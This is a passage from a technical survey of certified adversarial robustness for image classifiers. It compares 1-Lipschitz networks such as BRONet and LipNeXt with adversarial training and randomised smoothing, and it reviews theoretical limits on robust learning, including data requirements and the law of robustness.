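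BRONet gained about as much from generated images. Lai and colleagues added 4 million of them to the 50,000 real images of CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 7.7 points. Adding 1 million images to CIFAR-100 gave a gain of 8.9 points, and adding 2 million to ImageNet, which already has about 1.3 million training images, gave 3.1 points. Lai and colleagues also dropped weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in some of these runs, so the images may not account for all of the gain.

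The type of 1-Lipschitz layer matters much less. Lai and colleagues put seven types into the same architecture and trained them with generated images and the same loss. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. LOT scored lowest, but it needs so much memory that they could fit only two LOT layers instead of twelve. On ImageNet, they started from LiResNet, which had a certified accuracy of 35.3%, and changed one component at a time. The logit annealing loss added 1.3 points, a pooling step that preserves lengths added 0.5, and the BRO layers added another 0.5.

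LipNeXt depends most on the shift that moves information between neighbouring pixels. Without it, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all channels instead of a quarter of them gives 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position. Changing the activation function or how the image's edges are handled lowers certified accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

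### Billions of weights on ImageNet

At radius 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion weights has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, against 14.2% for a LiResNet with 51 million. Hu and colleagues highlight this gain of 8 points, but the networks differ about fortyfold in size. Plain accuracy rose more, from 18.8% to 41.0%. The larger network certifies more images because it classifies more of them correctly, even though the share of its correct predictions with a certificate is lower, at 55% against 76%.

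The advantage is smaller at radius 36/255. LipNeXt's 41.2% is 3.6 points above BRONet trained without generated images, but only 0.5 points above BRONet trained with them, although LipNeXt is more than twenty times larger. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt on generated images for ImageNet, so adding them might improve it further. They also trained a separate network for each radius. The one for 36/255 has 57.0% accuracy, and the one that reaches 22.4% at radius 1 is 16 points less accurate.

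A more controlled experiment used 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with radius 1 and a fixed depth of 32 layers. Hu and colleagues widened the network in four steps, each of which roughly doubled the number of weights, up to a billion. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%, so each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, and the gains had not begun to shrink. The gains from depth did shrink. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers gave only 26.8%. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion weights added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 at 36/255.

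### What the constraint costs in accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best accuracies of networks trained without regard for robustness: 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet. LipNeXt's accuracies are 7, 32 and 34 percentage points lower, respectively.

Those records were set by exceptional networks, so ordinary ones are a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 reaches about 93%. The largest LipNeXt has practically the same accuracy, but it needs far more weights and the generated images. On CIFAR-100, the widely used WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.8%, 17 points more than LipNeXt. On the ImageNet leaderboard that Bunzel used, the median entry reaches 82.6%, 26 points more than LipNeXt. So the reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks for poor accuracy is out of date on datasets with ten classes, but not on those with a hundred or a thousand.

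### Adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images, have no certificate but perform better under attack than 1-Lipschitz networks.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, compared both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with versions of ResNet-18. They limited the Lipschitz constant to various values of $L$ instead of tuning a temperature. Limiting the constant to $L$ has the same effect as multiplying a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by $L$ inside the loss. Their method, LiST, adjusts $L$ during training until the network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

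| Network | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Under attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.0% | – | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | – | 61.9% |
| $L = 1$ | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| $L = 4$ | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| $L = 32$ | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| $L = 128$ | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| LiST with an offset in the loss | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% |

The best constrained network is 9 points behind adversarial training under attack and 10 points behind in plain accuracy. The ranking appears similar on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. According to Bunzel, its 20 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks for this norm and radius average 91.8% accuracy and 76.4% under AutoAttack. A BRONet with 37 million weights, trained without generated images, reaches 81.1% accuracy and 62.6% under attack, even though it was attacked at a slightly smaller radius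 of 108/255, or 0.42.

The best-known results for adversarial training use the $\ell_\infty$ norm. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, using 300 million generated training images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised the record to 75.28% by adding operations that suppress small variations in a trained network's internal features. Bunzel still lists this model as the most robust in 2026.

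That 75% is not comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7%, because a change of 8/255 to every pixel value has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, about twelve times the radius of LipNeXt's certificates. When Lai and colleagues attacked a BRONet in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, its accuracy fell to 21.0% at 8/255.

BRONet does much better against smaller $\ell_\infty$ changes. At 2/255, its accuracy under attack is 68.8%, slightly above the 65.9% of STAPS, which is designed for $\ell_\infty$ certificates. But STAPS certifies 62.7% of images at that radius. BRONet's $\ell_2$ certificates at 108/255 convert to an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1.95/255 and cover only 42.5% of images.

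### Randomised smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers* counts Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the two leading ways to certify predictions in the $\ell_2$ norm.

That 2026 paper ranks both above a third family, which solves a relaxed version of the exact verification problem. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing is well ahead of 1-Lipschitz networks. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images with smoothing in 2019, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4%. Later smoothing methods improved the results by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

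The two kinds of score are not quite equivalent, because smoothing's guarantee holds with a stated probability. Smoothing also takes so much computation that most studies use at most 1,000 test images, as Hu and colleagues point out. Cohen and colleagues used 500 for ImageNet, which gives a sampling error of about 4 points either way, far too small to explain a difference of 15 points. The case for 1-Lipschitz networks on ImageNet therefore rests on speed and certainty rather than the share of images they certify.

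Certificates from randomized smoothing are conservative too. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applied smoothing to a LiResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that certified accuracy was below accuracy under attack. Accounting for the network's own Lipschitz continuity narrowed the gap, but the adjusted scores are approximations and do not count as certificates.

### Loose certificates or fragile predictions?

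Low certified accuracy can have three causes. The network may misclassify the original inputs, small perturbations may change its correct predictions, or the certificates may be too small to prove how stable those predictions are.

Lai and colleagues measured certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at the same $\ell_2$ radii for medium-sized BRONets. We can use their figures to sort all test images into four groups.

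| Dataset and radius | Wrong without attack | Flipped by the attack | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 18.9% | 5.0% | 6.2% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 18.9% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 45.7% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 108/255 | 45.7% | 18.8% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 59.0% | 4.7% | 7.1% | 29.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 108/255 | 59.0% | 13.5% | 15.2% | 12.3% |

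Flipped predictions are certainly fragile, because the attack produced an image that changes them. They make up 40% to 54% of the correct predictions that lack a certificate. The undecided ones are either stable predictions whose certificates are too small or fragile ones that AutoAttack failed to flip. Loose certification can therefore explain at most about half of the drop from plain to certified accuracy, or slightly more on Tiny-ImageNet.

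Massena and colleagues describe one reason the certificate is loose. It assumes that an attacker can move the scores in any direction by the full amount the Lipschitz constant allows, but a real network may have no nearby input that produces those scores. The looseness also depends on how the network is trained. With $L = 128$, Chiron and colleagues certified only 0.8% of images at 36/255, yet 32.8% survived AutoAttack at a radius more than three times as large.

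Better certificates would help BRONet most on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, where they could raise its certified accuracy by up to 22 points. On CIFAR-100 at 36/255, even perfect certificates could raise it only from 40.0% to 47.3%, because the network mislabels 45.7% of the images without any attack.

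## Could any training method close the gap?

A better training method might close the gap, since no known theorem rules it out for images. In common benchmarks, images of different classes are far enough apart for a 1-Lipschitz score to classify and certify nearly all of them. The theorems that prove limits on training rely on artificial problems or noisy labels. On CIFAR-10, the best-supported explanation for the shortfall is a lack of data, because robust classification seems to need far more training images than accurate classification does.

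### Image classes are far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distances between images with different labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10, a dataset of house numbers and a subset of ImageNet. Except for a handful of noisy examples, these images are separated by more than twice the usual attack radius, both within the training sets and between training and test images. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), half this distance is normally three to seven times the attack radius.

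Those are $\ell_\infty$ distances. The evidence for the $\ell_2$ norm is indirect. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained a 1-Lipschitz network until it classified almost every CIFAR-10 training image correctly with a certified radius of 1. Any two of these images with different labels must therefore be at least 2 apart. Certifying both at the usual radius of 36/255 requires a distance of only about 0.28.

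With such gaps, the nearest-image construction described earlier gives a 1-Lipschitz score that is correct and stable on all existing images. But building it requires the test labels, so it proves only that a solution exists. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the rest of its own class. A method that relies on the nearest training image then mislabels it, however wide the gap.

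### Accurate or stable, with a fixed architecture

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove that training can fail even when a stable and accurate network exists. Fix the number of layers of a ReLU network and the number of units in each. For certain two-class problems, given enough random examples, the following holds with high probability:

- some network of this architecture has zero loss and labels all training and validation examples correctly;
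- for every network of this architecture, a single tiny change, added to several of these examples, makes the network wrong on all of them;
- a network with a different architecture labels all the examples correctly and withstands small changes.

The result holds for every network of the chosen architecture, so neither a different loss nor adversarial training can avoid it.

The construction needs only two coordinates. In one version, the inputs are:

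| Input $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.286 | 0.222 | 0.182 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | $\delta$ | 0 | $\delta$ | 0 |
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The true label depends only on the first coordinate and changes at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The second coordinate is tiny but encodes the label. A network that outputs $x_2/\delta$ therefore classifies every example correctly, however many there are. An attacker can fool it by subtracting $\delta$ from the second coordinate of an input with label 1, which does not change the true label.

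To withstand this attack, a network must use the first coordinate, along which the labels alternate. When the second coordinate is 0, the output of a network with one hidden layer of $N$ ReLUs has at most $N + 1$ straight pieces. Each piece can cross the threshold between the classes only once, so the network can match at most $N + 1$ changes of label. With more hidden layers, the limit is the product $(N_1 + 1)(N_2 + 1)\cdots$. New values of $k$ keep appearing as more examples are drawn, so the number of label changes eventually exceeds any fixed limit, and a stable network has to grow with the data.

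### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to nearly all training methods, but only to very unusual data. Input $k$ is about $1/(2k^2)$ away from the nearest change in the true label. A hidden layer of 1,000 units can fit 1,001 label changes, so it fails only when the data include inputs about 0.0000005 from the true boundary. No correct classifier could certify a useful radius at those inputs. The theorem's stable network ignores the second coordinate, but its guaranteed radius shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples. The constants in the proof are also large, requiring more than 100 billion examples for the layer of 1,000 units.

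The argument fails if all inputs lie in a bounded region and the gap between the classes never falls below some fixed $g$. As explained earlier, some 1-Lipschitz network then classifies every input correctly and certifies it at a radius of, for example, $g/4$. This network could be enormous, but its size depends on the shape of the classes, not on the number of examples.

The theorem still applies when the Lipschitz constant is constrained, but the certificate then shows that the prediction is fragile. In the construction, the score $x_2 - \delta/2$ is 1-Lipschitz and labels every example correctly, but it certifies a radius of only $\delta/2$.

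### Networks that no algorithm can compute

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a network with the lowest possible training loss can exist even though no algorithm reliably finds it. In their model, an algorithm can read each training input to any finite number of digits, but never its exact value. They show that for some training sets, any randomised algorithm fails with a probability that can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, where failing means that its outputs on the training examples differ from the best network's by a fixed amount.

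The tiny coordinate $\delta$ again causes the difficulty. A small network can fit all the labels by using $\delta$ if it is positive, but no network of the given size can fit them if $\delta$ is exactly zero. An algorithm that has so far read only zeros cannot distinguish the two cases.

Bastounis and colleagues justify the inexact inputs on the grounds that computers store numbers such as 1/3 only approximately. But pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which computers store exactly, so this theorem does not directly limit training on images. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) similarly proves that no algorithm can always find the weights that minimize the loss of a network with one hidden layer. That result does not rule out approximating the network's function, and classification depends only on that function.

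Other barriers depend on the accuracy required. Liu and Hansen cite work by Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) on problems for which a suitable network provably exists, but no algorithm can compute one beyond a certain level of accuracy. The same three researchers also identified conditions under which an algorithm can compute an accurate and stable network, and built an example called FIRENET, according to *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), a paper on recovering images from scanner data. Recovering an image is a different task from labelling it, so neither result settles whether a training method could close the gap for classifiers.

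Liu and Hansen leave open whether anyone can compute the stable classifiers in their theorems, and how accurately. A single stable network is enough for images, because pixel values are bounded, but if the inputs are unbounded, the network may have to change with the input. Liu and Hansen call it a big open problem whether an algorithm can choose the right network each time, and they believe that fixing the fragility of modern AI depends on the answer.

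### Robust classifiers can be harder to learn

Prach and Lampert prove that a shortage of data can prevent robust learning even when accurate learning is trivial. For a training set of $n$ examples, they use inputs with $d = \lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 7$ coordinates. The first $d - 1$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and an unknown rule $\varphi$ assigns each combination of them a label of $+1$ or $-1$. The last coordinate is $\delta$ times the label, for some small $\delta$.

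The sign of the last coordinate always gives the right label, so an accurate classifier requires no learning. A robust classifier also exists. It rounds the first $d - 1$ coordinates to $\pm1$ and applies $\varphi$, so no change to the input shorter than 1 can alter its prediction.

To find this classifier, one has to learn $\varphi$. An attacker can set the last coordinate to zero with a change of length $\delta$, and the classifier then has to rely on the other coordinates. If their combination occurred in the training set, the label is known. If not, any guess is right half the time on average, because all rules are equally likely. The average robust accuracy of any learning method is therefore at most

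$$\frac12 + \frac{n}{2^d} < 51\%.$$

With 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10, $d$ is only 23. The first 22 coordinates have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set contains at most 1.2% of them.

The rule in this example is random, so a method can only memorise it. Labels of real images follow patterns, and we cannot tell from the theorem how many examples a method needs to learn them. Milder gaps appear in simpler problems. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies linear classifiers on problems where the number of examples needed for plain accuracy does not depend on the dimension. According to Prach and Lampert, learning the classifier with the largest margin can require $d$ times as many examples here.

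Exponentially many training examples are always enough. Suppose the inputs have $d$ coordinates between 0 and 1 and some classifier is perfectly robust at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\delta$. Inputs of different classes are then at least $2\delta$ apart. If a training example lies within $\delta$ of a new input, changing the input by less than $\delta/2$ leaves it closer to that example than to any example of another class. Prach and Lampert prove that with $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples, copying the label of the nearest example gives an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius $\delta/2$. For CIFAR-10 images and $\delta = 8/255$, that is more than $10^{4600}$ examples.

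### Consistency, and how long it takes

More encouragingly, Béthune and colleagues prove that for scores with a fixed limit on their Lipschitz constant, the lowest training loss converges to the lowest expected loss as the training set grows. Unconstrained networks have no such guarantee. The proof assumes bounded inputs and a loss that is a Lipschitz function of the score.

This is compatible with Prach and Lampert's theorem, because they choose the dimension after fixing the number of examples. If the dimension were fixed first, a large enough training set would contain every combination.

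To find out how large a training set must be, Béthune and colleagues consider classifiers that answer only when the score is at least $m$ in size. They bound the VC dimension $V$ of these classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for learning grows in proportion to $V$. If some inputs are at least $2m$ apart, a 1-Lipschitz score can equal $m$ or $-m$ at each of them in any pattern. For convex regions $\mathcal X$ that are not too small compared with $m$, this gives

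$$\left(\frac{1}{2m}\right)^d \frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal X)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \left(\frac{3}{m}\right)^d \frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal X)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)},$$

where $B$ is the unit ball. (The published lower bound has $m$ in place of $2m$, which makes it too large in two or more dimensions if $m$ is small.) For CIFAR-10 images and $m = 36/255$, the lower bound is above $10^{5000}$. For $m = 0$, $V$ is infinite.

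The upper bound does not depend on the size of the network. Béthune and colleagues conclude that a 1-Lipschitz network can be made arbitrarily large without risking overfitting, provided the margin is chosen well. At the margins used for images, however, no dataset is nearly large enough for this guarantee to apply. Prach and Lampert's network certified almost all its training images at radius 1 but did much worse on test images.

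A larger margin relative to the constant does help in practice. Béthune and colleagues trained a network at several temperatures, using from 2% to 100% of CIFAR-10's training images. At low temperatures, training and validation accuracy were close even with few images, but both soon stopped improving. At higher temperatures, the network needed more images before the two accuracies were close.

### More images help more than anything else

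Prach and Lampert then tested whether the amount of data limits robustness on real images. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points to certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less. With long enough training, a convolutional network and a fully connected one did about equally well, so the built-in assumptions of convolutions seem to do little for robustness.

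If this rate continued, raising certified accuracy from 62% with 50,000 images to 95% would take between six and seven more doublings, or roughly 5 million images. This estimate is too optimistic, because the curve has to flatten as it approaches 100%, as it already does on MNIST. Generated images also seem to help less than real ones. The ones Lai and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 raised BRONet's certified accuracy by only about 1.2 points per doubling of the training set, though BRONet's higher starting accuracy may explain part of the difference.

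Prach and Lampert suggest that robust accuracy may depend on how close the nearest training images are. On CIFAR-10, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks with more data as if the images filled a space of about 28 dimensions. Doubling the data reduces this distance by only 2.4%, and halving it takes $2^{28}$ (about 270 million) times as many images. They estimate that bringing the nearest neighbours to a distance of about 1 would require at least $10^{31}$ images. This limit applies to the nearest-neighbour rule, and a method that makes better use of the patterns in images could need far fewer.

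CIFAR-10 also contains faint but useful features, like the tiny coordinate in the hypercube example. Prach and Lampert sorted the directions in image space by how much the images vary along them. The weakest 2,560 of the 3,072 directions contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on these alone reached 85% test accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network trained on them reached only 9% certified accuracy, even on its training images, because small changes can erase such faint features. When Prach and Lampert combined these directions with the 16 strongest ones and left out those in between, an ordinary network still reached 86% accuracy, but certified accuracy was 35%, compared with 62% on complete images. Robust classifiers therefore cannot use much of the information that makes ordinary classification easy.

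The architecture does not seem to cause the gap. Depending on the setting of the loss, the same 1-Lipschitz network reached either 93.2% accuracy with no certified accuracy, or 76.8% accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy. It can generalise well and can fit its training data robustly, but Prach and Lampert found no setting at which it did both.

### The law of robustness

A network might also be too small to be robust. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes far more weights than merely fitting them. Suppose a family of functions has $p$ adjustable weights, and one of them fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions better than the noise should allow, by an amount $\varepsilon$. Then, up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must satisfy

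$$L \gtrsim \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ weights are enough to fit the labels, but keeping $L$ bounded takes about $nd$.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that Lipschitz functions of a random input $x$ rarely stray far from their mean:

$$\mathbb P\bigl(|f(x) - \mathbb E f| \ge t\bigr) \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

Normally distributed inputs with a typical length of 1 satisfy this with $c = 1$. In 3,072 dimensions, a 1-Lipschitz function is then within 0.05 of its mean for at least 95% of such inputs.

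A rough calculation explains the law. To fit noise, a function must go up where the noise is positive and down where it is negative. Since an $L$-Lipschitz function varies by only about $L/\sqrt d$, the chance that a given function matches $n$ random noise values well enough is about $e^{-nd\varepsilon^2/(2L^2)}$. A family with $p$ weights behaves like roughly $e^p$ functions. For one of them to fit the noise, $p$ must be at least about $nd\varepsilon^2/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

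The threshold of $nd$ weights is about 154 million for CIFAR-10, between the sizes of BRONet and the larger LipNeXt networks. For ImageNet it is about 200 billion, a hundred times the size of the largest LipNeXt. But the threshold is much lower if the relevant dimension is that of the set on which the images lie. If that set has 28 dimensions, the threshold for CIFAR-10 would be 1.4 million weights, and every recent network would exceed it.

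The theorem also doesn't cover data without label noise. If a flat boundary separates two classes by a wide gap, a linear score with $d + 1$ weights and a small Lipschitz constant can fit any number of examples. So the theorem does not rule out a small robust classifier for well-separated image classes.

Later work changes the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for arbitrary data, without the factor $\sqrt d$. It also proves a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for networks of any size, but $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the original rate holds under a weaker form of concentration if the network is not too large compared with the number of examples. For much larger networks, the guaranteed lower bound is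 smaller, and a bounded Lipschitz constant then requires only about $n\sqrt d$ weights, up to logarithmic factors.

### The same law for labels

von Berg and colleagues extend the law from scores to label maps, using their version of class stability, the expected distance to the decision boundary. They consider a finite family $\mathcal F$ of two-class label maps and treat $p = \log|\mathcal F|$ as the number of weights. If every map in the family has an error rate of at least $R^*$ on new data, then with high probability any map whose training error is at most $R^* - \varepsilon$ has class stability below the larger of the two terms

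$$\frac{3K\sqrt c}{\varepsilon}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{8c\,\ln(6K/\varepsilon)}{d}},$$

where $K$ is a constant. The family must have at least $n$ weights by this measure, and $R^*$ must be at least $\varepsilon$. With about $n$ weights, class stability can be at most of order $1/\sqrt d$. A stability that does not shrink with the dimension requires about $nd$ weights.

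Isoperimetry alone imposes much of this limit. On a convex domain, the signed distance to the decision boundary is 1-Lipschitz, so it stays within about $\sqrt{c/d}$ of its mean. If both classes are common, the signed distance is often positive and often negative, so its mean is also of order $\sqrt{c/d}$. Class stability is then at most of this order for every classifier, however large. The second term in the bound is already that big, so the theorem adds little for balanced classes that share one such distribution. Von Berg and colleagues note that their results extend to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, where a boundary can run between distant clusters. That version is more relevant to images.

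Class stability is not enough when the weights are continuous. Changing $w$ from 0.001 to $-0.001$ barely changes the score $w\tanh(x)$ but flips almost every label. Von Berg and colleagues therefore replace class stability with the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. For a two-class score, this is the average certified radius, counting wrong predictions as well as right ones. This measure satisfies a bound of the same form, with an extra logarithmic factor.

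They tested the prediction on ordinary networks of increasing width, trained to at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As width increased, class stability (estimated with attacks) and test accuracy both rose and then levelled off. They suggest that stability levels off as networks approach the best classifier their architecture allows. The results are consistent with the law but do not test its threshold. The largest fully connected network for CIFAR-10 had about 36 million weights, less than a quarter of $nd$, and its test accuracy was only around 50%.

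A network with enough weights is not necessarily robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two simplified models of neural networks. The first trains only the last layer, over random features, and stays fragile at every size. The second approximates the training of very wide networks, and the trained model meets the law once it has about $nd$ weights. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for labels, and whether gradient descent tends to find the more stable classifiers among those that fit the data.
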